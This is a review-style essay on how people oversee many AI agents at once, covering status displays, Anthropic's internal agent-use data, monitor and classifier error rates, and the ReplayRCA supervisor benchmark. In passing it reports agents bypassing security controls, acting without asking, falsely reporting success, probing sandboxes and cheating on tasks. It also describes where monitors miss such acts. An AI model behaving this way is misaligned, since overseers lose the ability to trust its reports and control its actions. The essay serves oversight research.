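ParallelPilot did not significantly improve participants' perceived control, their success in redirecting agents, their confidence in correcting an agent, their trust in its output or their confidence in delegating without watching. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the output easier to check, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

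The tool may still have improved perceived control. In a study this small, a p-value of 0.41 is compatible with a true improvement of a full point. But the same people's ratings for noticing when an agent needed them rose by more than two and a half points, so any gain in control was probably much smaller than that.

The main explanation is that knowing an agent is making progress is different from knowing that its work is right. Suppose agent 5's card turns green with the summary "refunds added, tests passed". Ben now knows that the agent has stopped and reported success. To find out whether refunds work, he still has to know how the business handles a partial refund, read the code that calculates it and perhaps try one. If the card had turned yellow instead, he would have known that agent 5 had a question, but he would still have had to work out the answer.

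An agent that is doing the wrong thing may raise no warning, because it is active, has no errors, and has not asked a question.

Participants suggested a second explanation, that the tool removed work that had been useful to them. Two said that switching between agents unaided forced them to reconstruct what each one was doing, which refreshed their memory. They did this less often with the board. One participant described "giving up my internal representation", and another reported "not thinking as hard". This fits Endsley and Kiris's conclusion about passive processing, and the suggestion that air traffic controllers build their picture of the traffic partly by issuing clearances. However, the comments come from only a few people, and nobody tested how well participants knew the code.

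The plan may also have encouraged people to keep work moving. One participant noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" and was less likely to question an agent or inspect its work closely. A board with a "next" column makes an idle agent look like a problem but doesn't show when someone has approved work hastily.

The experiment gave participants little reason to resist this, because they did not have to review code or merge the agents' changes into one program. Long and colleagues checked that each ticket reported as finished corresponded to changes in the code, but they did not measure whether participants had verified or understood those changes, so the quality of the extra 1.5 tickets is unknown. The study also left out merging, when many conflicts appear. Two agents could each finish a ticket in a separate copy of the program, and both tickets would count even if the copies could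 not be combined.

The short tasks could have affected the results in either direction. People can remember a lot about three agents over 20 minutes, so the logs may be more valuable in a project that lasts weeks. But a developer who follows such a project mainly through summaries may lose touch with the code more completely than anyone could in 20 minutes.

Long and colleagues recommend making it easy to get from a status to the evidence behind it. ParallelPilot already has a button that opens the agent's terminal. They also suggest matching the amount of detail to the task. A one-line summary may be enough for a corrected typo, but a change to a database's structure deserves a closer look.

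### Displays that show evidence

People may still misjudge evidence when it is easier to reach. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, 12 people each ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

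Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that lists the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, with links from each item to the relevant screenshots and text. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half with this display and half with the original one, which showed the agent's steps in order. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the original.

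This small gain came from people accepting more right answers, not from catching more wrong ones. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The original display led people to reject a right answer twice, which accounts for the two additional correct judgements.

People caught errors faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The design may have contributed to this, because the researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick.

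These people were reviewing finished answers one at a time, which is easier than supervising several agents. Still, the result might change how one reads the flat control ratings for ParallelPilot. Its users had gained little new ability to check the agents' work, so a large rise in perceived control would have been more worrying.

In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to base each project's status on evidence. Their display shows about three dozen projects on one screen, each with a progress bar. A separate agent writes a weighted checklist for each project, so the agents doing the work do not define what counts as done. When a working agent finishes a task, it files a receipt that names the checklist item and the supporting files. The software accepts the receipt only if the item is on the list and the files match a digital fingerprint. Parts of the bar that rest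 on an agent's earlier estimate appear in a lighter shade.

For example, if an agent reports completing 23 of 30 test runs, up from 17, and the test runs make up 30% of the project, the bar moves by six percentage points. The weights can keep the bar from being misleading. One hardware project had passed all 30 checks of its components but stood at 25%, because most of the remaining work was assembling the components and testing the result.

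The receipts make it harder for an agent to advance the bar with an unsupported claim. A fingerprint can show that a file has not changed since the agent filed the receipt, but not that the agent ran the right test or that the result means what the agent reports. Ye and colleagues describe about 30 people in their lab using the display, but have not yet compared it with an ordinary table of projects in a controlled study. Their account does show the need for a display of this kind, since ten of the 36 projects in one workspace were blocked or waiting for someone's decision.

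### Failures that people notice late

Status boards are best at showing failures that interrupt the work, and these may not be the worst ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users each rated examples from five of 23 categories of failure. The categories they considered more serious were generally the ones they expected to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61).

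The serious and hard-to-notice failures included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and reporting an action that never happened. On ParallelPilot's board, an agent's card would not turn yellow if the agent failed to ask a question it should have asked, and a false report of success would turn the card green. In one case Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, an agent left one of 15 files unchanged but reported otherwise, and the user discovered this only later. A list of the files the agent had touched might have revealed the omission, but only to someone who compared the list with the task.

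The ratings are people's impressions of written scenarios, so they don't measure how long failures went unnoticed. The study probably also understates how common hidden failures are. Five of 17 people said an agent had bypassed a security control while working for them, but this may also have happened to some of the other 12 without their knowing.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides more direct evidence that checking can miss such failures. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected agents' output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied considerably. A display might help by listing what nobody has tested alongside what has passed.

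One participant in Mittal and colleagues' study had adopted a simpler safeguard after an agent went beyond its task. The participant now reads the actual changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary. This works as long as the developer has time to read everything the agents change.

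## Anthropic's workforce: agents that produce more than people can read

Reading every change before accepting it is a good habit, but people with several agents may not have the time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, would spend half their working week reading everything their agents wrote. Engineers could not finish the reading even if they read day and night.

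### What the company counted

Wilmers and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used personnel records, logs of agents' activity, calendars, Slack messages and the scorecards that hiring managers fill in after job interviews. Dominguez (2026) reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that they also interviewed 17 employees.

Most of the study's figures cover interactive agents, which an employee directs in a session, and leave out agents that run on their own. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. If all the work took place in office hours, six to one would mean about six agents running per person at any moment. The usual number may be lower, because agents can keep working into the evening.

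In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. Usage data showed that Claude Code took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

Output rose as the agents worked more hours. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, and found that engineers produced more code after adopting them. The method adjusts for lasting differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in the same month, according to Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Someone might have adopted an agent because they were about to start a big project.

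They also checked whether the extra code was worse. They compared how much agent-written and hand-written code people deleted or reversed within 90 days, for the same employee, month and part of the program, and found no significant difference. This is good evidence against a flood of obviously broken code, but weaker evidence about subtle faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before removing it. Some of the agents' code may last 90 days only because nobody had time to read it.

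### Agents that wait for people

Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose title quotes an employee. The number is hard to interpret, though it sounds like an extreme version of the delays in the drone experiments.

Cummings and Mitchell's extended fan-out formula gives too low a figure when it is applied to elapsed time. If agents work for 20 minutes in every 100 and wait for the other 80, fan-out is 20/80 + 1 = 1.25. One person could then oversee little more than one agent, yet Anthropic's employees clearly run several. The formula assumes that the overseer is on duty throughout, but elapsed time includes meetings, lunch and the hours after people have gone home.

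Suppose an employee starts an agent session at 9 a.m. By 6 p.m., the agent has worked for four hours and waited for five, or 56% of the time. It then asks a question, but the employee goes home and answers at 9 a.m. the next day. The agent has now waited for 20 of the 24 hours, or 83%. The increase comes entirely from one question left unanswered overnight, which is not evidence of how overloaded the employee was.

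It is also unclear whether the waiting matters. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent is cheap compared with an idle employee, and a busy one may be doing something nobody needs. A company could eliminate most of the waiting by telling agents to approve their own requests, but some waiting is good for oversight because an agent that has stopped to ask has not yet done anything wrong.

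The more worrying finding is that the waiting agents make trivial requests as urgently as serious ones. One engineer compared them to children, who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with a paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and others, more than twenty years old, on what automation needs to be a good teammate. One requirement is a model of what the other people are doing and what they believe, because without it an agent cannot judge whether its question is worth an interruption.

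Each of these agents may be right that it cannot continue without an answer. But each describes how urgent the answer is for its own task, and the overseer needs to compare tasks. Ranking requests by how urgent they sound would therefore be a mistake, even if every agent described its position accurately.

### How much there is to read

Wilmers and colleagues estimated the reading load from the average number of tokens that agents produced, assuming that people read 250 words a minute. A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word. The hours and the first three departments' shares of a 40-hour week come from Hochstein's account. The last column shows how much of the output someone could get through by reading for an hour a day.

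| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Share read in five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 42% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 19% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 12% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 1.2% |

A week has only 168 hours. A minority of engineers who run very large fleets may be raising the engineers' average. But the finance staff have far less output to read than the engineers, and they could not keep up either.

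The speed at which agents write leads to a similar result. Long and colleagues, in their review of earlier research, cite a study in which coding agents produced 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second. An average adult reads about 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. The number of full-time readers a fleet needs is

readers = N × d × g / r,

where N is the number of agents, d is the share of time each spends writing, g is its writing speed and r is a person's reading speed. For six agents that never stop writing, this gives between 38 and 53 readers.

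If agents wait 80% of the time and write for the rest, d is 0.2 and the same six agents need about 8 to 11 readers. Even this estimate is probably too high, because agents spend part of their working time running tests or waiting for other programs. The engineers' 424 hours would occupy 10.6 people working 40 hours each. The two results agree partly by luck, since nobody measured all four quantities for the same people, but both suggest a shortfall of about ten to one.

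The formula also gives the largest fleet whose output one person could read in full. At these speeds, N × d has to be below about 0.11 to 0.16, so someone who did nothing but read could keep up with only one agent that wrote for seven to nine minutes in each hour. An overseer would have to stop reading everything long before reaching six agents.

Nobody needs to read everything, however. Much of an agent's output is repeated test results, copied code and abandoned attempts. A manager with six human assistants would not read all their drafts. So good oversight takes less work than the amount of output suggests, perhaps much less.

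The calculation also understates the work in some respects. Checking whether a sentence is true is much harder than reading it at 250 words a minute. Code takes longer to read than prose, and Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute while a focused person reads 20 to 40. The calculation also treats each agent's output separately, but someone who had read both plans for the payments file in full, an hour apart, might still not connect them.

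A summary can make the reading manageable, but to cut 424 hours of reading to five, it has to leave out about 84 of every 85 words. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single task. Those 3,200 words take 13 minutes to read, and a summary at the same ratio would be about 38 words long.

A 38-word summary has room for the facts that agent 5 has added refunds, edited four files and passed its tests, but little room for the name of the function that the agent's work depends on, which was the one detail Ben needed. When summaries are this short, whoever or whatever writes them largely decides what the overseer can know.

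### Managing instead of doing

Anthropic's employees have responded by spending more of their time on what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which means organising and supervising agents instead of doing a task with them. Meta-work rose from about 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. In an April 2026 staff survey, 20% of respondents said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to ITHome's (IT之家) *Anthropic报告* (2026).

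Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives the 22% as the share of employees' time spent managing agents, but the other accounts give it as a share of sessions. For someone who spends the morning with Claude and the afternoon in meetings, meta-work could make up 22% of sessions but much less of the day. A share of sessions also leaves out time spent silently watching an agent, because watching produces no session of its own.

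Employees built tools and dashboards to show what agents were doing, wrote standing instructions, and had agents review each other's work. Some built an agent to sort other agents' requests, and some gave agents performance reviews. Non-technical staff have personal agents that watch their email and calendars, send them to-do lists, and explain what their next meeting is for.

These responses affect awareness differently. A standing instruction, such as "never change the database without asking", settles a question once instead of in every session. This reduces interruptions without hiding anything, at least while the instruction still suits the work. Long and colleagues note that many developers also use standing instructions to make agents write shorter logs and fewer explanations. That saves reading, but an overseer who later needs to know why agent 5 chose its approach may find that it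 never recorded a reason. It seems safer to keep the full record and shorten only what appears on the screen.

A dashboard mostly supports level 1 awareness, as ParallelPilot's did. Agents that review or sort other agents' work take over some of the level 2 task, because they judge what an event means before a person has seen it. They can read as fast as the other agents write, which no employee can, but employees still have to read their reviews. If a reviewing agent writes one page for every ten it reads, the engineers' 424 hours of reading become 42, which is still more than a full work week. The reviewing agent therefore needs to be very selective, and the employee then depends on its selection. Separate tests are needed to check whether such agents select the right things.

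The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The company's growth explains part of this, but meeting time is up 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody. ITHome reports that the company attributes the increase to the importance of trust and accountability between people. Overseers could be finding out in meetings that their agents' work conflicts, though nobody has measured this. While overseers are in meetings, their agents wait or work unwatched.

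A longer-term problem is who will oversee the agents. The share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and hiring managers now look more for judgement and independence. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as junior ones. Bainbridge had raised the same problem for automated plants. Anthropic can hire experienced engineers from other companies for some years, but the industry as a whole can't.

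### Thousands of agents at once

The company as a whole has a larger oversight problem than the individual employees described in the study. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's main internal platform in September 2026. Anthropic had a little over 3,500 employees, so there were eight or nine agents per employee, counting staff such as lawyers and recruiters. Looking at every agent for one minute would take 500 hours, and most of the agents would have moved on to other work by then.

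At this size, automatic monitors have to watch the agents, and people see what the monitors pass on. Anthropic proposes that AI companies publish measurements of how well they oversee agents' actions and can intervene in them. One natural measurement is coverage, the share of actions that some monitor examines. High coverage is necessary, but it doesn't ensure that harmful actions are caught. If a monitor examines 99% of actions and flags 70% of the harmful ones among them, about 31% of harmful actions get through, assuming they are equally common among the actions it doesn't examine. The monitor did examine nearly all of the ones that get through, so raising coverage to 100% would reduce the 31% only to 30%.

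False alarms are the other constraint. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents takes one action a minute, or 1.8 million actions an hour in total, and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. People would receive 180 false alarms an hour. EEMUA 191, the industrial alarm guide, would allow one operator about six alarms an hour in steady operation, so the company would need 30 people on every shift to dismiss them. These rates are invented, but even a tiny false alarm rate will cause this problem in a fleet of this size. The company can add staff, combine related alarms or make the monitor less sensitive, though a less sensitive monitor will probably miss some real problems.

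A November 2026 experiment shows an even larger gap between agents and people, on a task suited to such a gap. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent and 999 helpers write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 results from an earlier version. They finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them.

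The earlier version, written under a researcher's direction in September, had used roughly six billion tokens. The new team used about two billion. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 100,000 hours to read them, or 48 years of 40-hour weeks without a holiday. Following the work live would have taken about 3,500 people, roughly the whole company.

A person could instead have looked at the database the agents shared, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work, and at the common store where they submitted proofs for a grader to check. These would have shown how many of the 60 statements had passed, which tasks agents had claimed and how long each had been open. The grader's verdicts are evidence in the sense used for Ana and Ben's shared picture, while the notes are the agents' own accounts.

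For the proof, the verdicts were nearly enough. A program checks every step, so a person only has to confirm that the final statement and its definitions express Fermat's theorem. That reading is short, however long the proof is. Few tasks in a company can be checked this way. No program can certify that a refund policy is fair or that a marketing plan will work, so a person has to spend time reaching the verdict.

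The verdict also covers only the result. A correct proof could come from an agent that had spent an hour trying to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in. Martin and colleagues therefore cut the sandboxes off from the internet and used a classifier, a model that sorts acceptable actions from suspicious ones, to check every command and file edit before it ran. Another monitor reviewed each of the team's actions offline, so unlike the classifier, it could discover harm but not prevent it. The sandbox is the most dependable of the three safeguards while agents' tools are as limited as they were here, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing what the agents do. But agents that do a company's ordinary work usually need access to its email, data or customers.

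Early attempts at the September project failed because the agents themselves lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Moving to a platform with a shared graph solved this. The graph linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, and any agent could ask which pieces were ready to work on. People could have used the same graph, since its links show what a delay or an error would affect. Fleets that coordinate through a structure like this may be much easier to oversee than fleets that coordinate through thousands of messages.

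### What nobody asked the employees

Anthropic has unusually good data on its employees and agents, but it is one company studying itself. It sells those agents, and the report came out while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned its motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's staff are also among the most eager users of agents, so a hospital or a bank should not expect the same ratios. In November, three of the report's four researchers published Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies. That sample is broader but still not independent, because all of those companies use Claude.

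A commercial motive seems less of a problem for the findings on attention than for those on productivity, because a company that wants to sell agents has little to gain from reporting that its own staff can't read what they produce. It would still help if outsiders could check. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and have them verify its safety practices, though confidentiality might limit what they can publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help competitors. Evaluators may face fewer such restrictions when they study oversight, since it may involve fewer trade secrets than the speed of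 AI research, which was the subject of METR's assessment.

The study's larger limitation is that it measures attention, not awareness. Its figures cover how long agents waited, how much they wrote and how many sessions went to managing them, but not what employees knew. An engineer who read 1% of the output might have picked the important parts and understood the work well, while a colleague in marketing could read nearly all of it without noticing that two agents had promised customers different prices.

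Anthropic could fairly easily test how well employees keep track of their agents by using freeze probes. These would ask employees, at random moments, which agents were running, what each had last changed, and which would next take an irreversible action. The logs already contain most of the answers, so scoring would take little extra work. Comparing the scores of people with three, six and twelve agents would show the point at which they start to lose track of the work, which the 80% and 424-hour figures don't measure.

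## ReplayRCA: AI supervisors that decide what reaches a person

An AI supervisor is a model that monitors other agents' work and decides which parts a person should see. It can read every trace, which Anthropic's employees could not do, and escalate a few. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. Under that framing, an escalation rule has to balance the attention an interruption takes against the risk of letting an agent continue.

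Many developers already rely on something similar. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier replaced permission prompts by default for subscribers on four plans. The classifier checks each tool call before the agent makes it. Anthropic wants it to catch overeager agents, such as one that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository.

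In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well models supervise agents that make honest mistakes. They scored each supervisor by what happened after it stepped in.

### Replaying a failed run

The agents in the test worked in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they compensated customers for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name. A program compared the shop's final records with the correct ones, to the cent.

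The simulation is deterministic, so software can restore it to the exact state before any step. To test a diagnosis, Canale and Soulis gave a model the full record of a failed run and asked it to name one step and one replacement action. The software restored the state before that step and carried out the replacement, and the original agent then continued by itself. It did this five times. For comparison, it also continued five times from the same step with its own original action, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo. The score is

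causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

The placebo is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the software restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

In one failed run, the only fault was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Grok 4.7 replaced the email, and the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo, for a score of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed every time, compared with three successes in five under the placebo, for a score of −60. A reader might have found both diagnoses convincing.

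Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures this way. Grok 4.7 had the highest average, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, and some of these probably needed more than one correction.

### Supervising a run as it happens

In the live test, the supervisor was not told whether a run would fail. It saw the run so far and the agent's next action before each irreversible step, which meant refunds, cancellations, emails, stock adjustments and the agent's declaration that it had finished. The supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run.

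The net score for a run was the causal repair minus a five-point penalty for interrupting. A run without an intervention scored zero. Five models supervised the same 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Net gain, in points | Gain on failing runs, before the charge | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in sound runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
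| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

The experiment could not show which of the top two was better. The order of the five stayed the same when Canale and Soulis varied the penalty from zero to 20 points.

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so they differed mainly in how well they chose the correction. If a supervisor only has to alert a person, who then chooses the correction, the last two columns matter more than the net gain. Claude Haiku 5.5 did at least as well as the leaders in those columns. However, they also count interventions made too early or for the wrong reason.

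Of the 25 sound runs, 18 came from one strong agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which produced none of the failing runs. A supervisor could therefore have kept its false alarms low by recognising Qwen's style and leaving its runs alone, without judging the work. To check for this, Canale and Soulis added six successful runs by the weaker agents, which four of the five supervisors watched. Across all supervisors, false alarms occurred in 5 of 59 reviews of weaker agents' successes (8%) and in 16 of 90 reviews of Qwen's (18%), the opposite of what guessing from style should have produced. The false alarms did almost no damage, since the agents usually still finished the task.

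GPT-6.1 Sol came last as a live supervisor, although it had been among the better models at diagnosing failures afterwards. On the same 62 failing runs, it gained 45.2 points as a diagnoser and 30.6 as a live supervisor. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. Of the four models that did both jobs, only this one showed a clear gap, but that is still a good reason not to choose a supervisor by how well it explains failures.

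### When most runs are sound

In ReplayRCA, 71% of the supervised runs were heading for failure. A fleet in ordinary use should have far fewer failures, so an alert would be less likely to indicate a real one.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a fleet completes 1,000 runs a day and 20 of them contain a serious failure. A supervisor catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 8% of the sound runs. It sends up 16 real cases and about 78 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

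pc / (pc + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of runs that fail, c is the share of failures the supervisor catches and f is the share of sound runs it flags. Here it comes to 17%, or about one alert in six. With ReplayRCA's mix of runs, 96% of the same supervisor's alerts would be real.

Catching all 20 failures would raise the 17% only to 20%, so the false-alarm rate matters most. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised two false alarms in 25 runs, or 8%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 26%. Among 980 sound runs, that would mean roughly 10 to 255 false alarms.

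Frequent checks increase the share of sound runs that a supervisor interrupts. ReplayRCA's runs averaged 17 checkpoints, so a supervisor that wrongly stopped 0.5% of sound actions would interrupt about 8% of sound runs, if its mistakes were independent.

The false-alarm rate also varies from model to model. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a small model looking for agents that cheated on their tasks flagged 39 of 113 honest successes. An even smaller model flagged only two, but it flagged hardly anything else either. A supervisor can therefore have a low false-alarm rate and still miss most cheating.

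A lower failure rate would also change ReplayRCA's ranking. If 2% of runs failed and interventions in sound runs neither helped nor hurt, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 would each gain about 0.4 points per run after the charge. GPT-6 Luna would lose about one point, so the shop would be better off without it.

Someone also has to deal with the alerts. The transcripts of ReplayRCA's 62 failed runs averaged 14,347 tokens, or about 43 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. Reading 94 transcripts of that length would take nearly 70 hours.

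### Deciding which alerts to send

A supervisor does not have to treat every suspicion alike. In the simplest rule, it escalates when

q × H > C,

where q is the probability that something is wrong, H is the harm a person could prevent and C is the cost of the interruption. If an interruption costs $5, a possible $50 error is worth escalating when q is above 10%. For a deletion that could cost $50,000, the threshold is 0.01%, so a person should see practically every one. A single threshold for the whole fleet would therefore send up too many small matters or too few dangerous ones. The rule also assumes that the supervisor's probabilities are about right, which somebody has to check against outcomes.

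Ranking lets the overseer start with the runs most likely to have failed and stop when time runs out. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied cases in simulated customer-service runs where agents reported completing something they had not done. A simple program ranked the runs for review by scoring the words in each one. About 7% of the test runs contained such a false report. The last two columns apply the program's error rates to the illustrative fleet, where only 2% of runs have one.

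| Share of test runs flagged | Faulty runs found | Flags that were right | Real and false alerts in the fleet | Alerts that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 10 and 15 | 41% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 14 and 53 | 21% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 18 and 145 | 11% |

The last row has eight more detected failures than the first, but also 130 more false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on H and C.

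In the same test, the best AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found only 13% of the faulty runs when it flagged 10% of all runs. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. These models are now old, and current ones may be less easily misled.

A second check reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions. gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's evaluation of its auto mode, in which the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and the full system only 0.4%. The share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, although only 52 such actions were tested. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 actions were harmful, the first stage would produce about 19 real alerts and 83 false ones. The full system would produce about 17 real alerts and four false ones, raising the share of alerts that are real from under one in five to about four in five.

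Those rates depend heavily on the work. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones.

The second check can also be a stronger model that intervenes. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, built a lightweight alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer. In reruns of 70 tasks that had failed, the alarm triggered help from Claude Opus 5 on 38, and 23 of the 70 then succeeded. Having Claude Opus 5 replan all 70 from the start also led to 23 successes. But the alarm had also flagged 46 of the 290 tasks that the agent originally completed, and when those 46 were rerun with the stronger model's help, eight failed. Some of the eight might have failed on any rerun, but false alarms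 may not usually be as harmless as they were in ReplayRCA.

### What the overseer stops seeing

An overseer who relies on an AI supervisor mostly learns the supervisor's account of what went wrong. In ReplayRCA's live test, that account was one or two sentences long. To produce it, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote an average of about 59,000 tokens per run, several times the length of a typical transcript, so nobody could practically read its reasoning either.

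Another supervisor might have diagnosed the failure differently. When two models diagnosed the same failure in ReplayRCA, they chose the same step 62% of the time. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failure twice, it chose the same step 74% of the time. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices with the step that people had marked as decisive in 126 failed runs, and recent models matched it in about half. An alert that identifies step 34 as the cause is therefore best treated as a suggestion about where to look first.

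The supervisor misses some kinds of failure more than others, and the overseer cannot see the ones it misses. Kumar and colleagues' alarm looks for signs of struggle, such as repeated actions, long runs and phrases like "different approach". With a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, it caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, but none in document editing or the media player, where agents tended to fail quickly and then report success. In one document task, the agent showed no unusual behaviour as it correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style.

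Signs of failure also differ between jobs. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones in Kumar and colleagues' study, but shorter than successful ones in one of CatchBench's coding collections. A rule based on run length and tuned on the first would flag the wrong runs in the second. Improving the agent can also make a tuned alarm less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planner without changing the alarm's threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

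A supervisor that reads one run at a time, as in all these tests, would also miss the conflict between agents 2 and 5. Someone would have to give it both plans and ask it to compare them.

The least visible loss is the overseer's sense of what normal work looks like. A supervisor that works well filters out ordinary runs, but overseers need to compare alerts with those runs to keep their mental models of the agents up to date. In the illustrative fleet, one alert in six is a serious failure, compared with only one run in 50. Someone who reads only alerts may come to think the agents are much worse than they are, or may see so many false alarms that they mistake the next serious failure for another one.

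### Reading runs that raised no alert

The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged runs, as a team might do with actions that an approval filter has passed. There seems to be no study of how this affects people who oversee AI agents, so the case for it rests mostly on arithmetic, which is not very encouraging.

In the illustrative fleet, about 906 runs a day raise no alert, and four of them contain a serious failure. An overseer would need more than three and a half hours a day to read five of the 906. After 20 working days, the overseer would have read 100 runs and had about a 36% chance of finding even one of the 80 missed failures.

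Reading runs at random is thus a poor way to find rare failures, but it can still show the overseer what ordinary work looks like, and a few runs a week might be enough for that. Mixing these runs in with the alerts, unlabelled, would probably help, because the overseer would have to judge each run on its merits and the team could see whether people can tell real failures from sound runs.

To find misses, a team should read more of the kinds of runs its supervisor handles badly. Suppose 100 short runs a day end with a confident report, and three of the day's four misses are among them. Reading 100 of these runs over a month would find three failures on average, with a 95% chance of finding at least one. The team should still sample a few runs from the rest of the fleet, because it may not know all of its supervisor's weaknesses. It should also record how likely each run was to be picked.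 Otherwise it will mistake the failure rate among the runs it sampled most heavily for the rate in the whole fleet.

### Checking a summary against the record

Overseers have time to read only a few traces, so they depend on summaries, which the agents usually write themselves. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

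Summaries are meant to leave things out, so the low figure is not a fault in itself. More worryingly, the reports were almost equally sparse whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's code, so a sparse report gives an overseer hardly any warning. When an agent had departed from its original plan, its report also tended to describe work closer to that plan. If agent 5 planned to reuse the payment function and then wrote a new one, its report might still suggest that it had followed the plan, and Ben would be looking for the wrong conflict.

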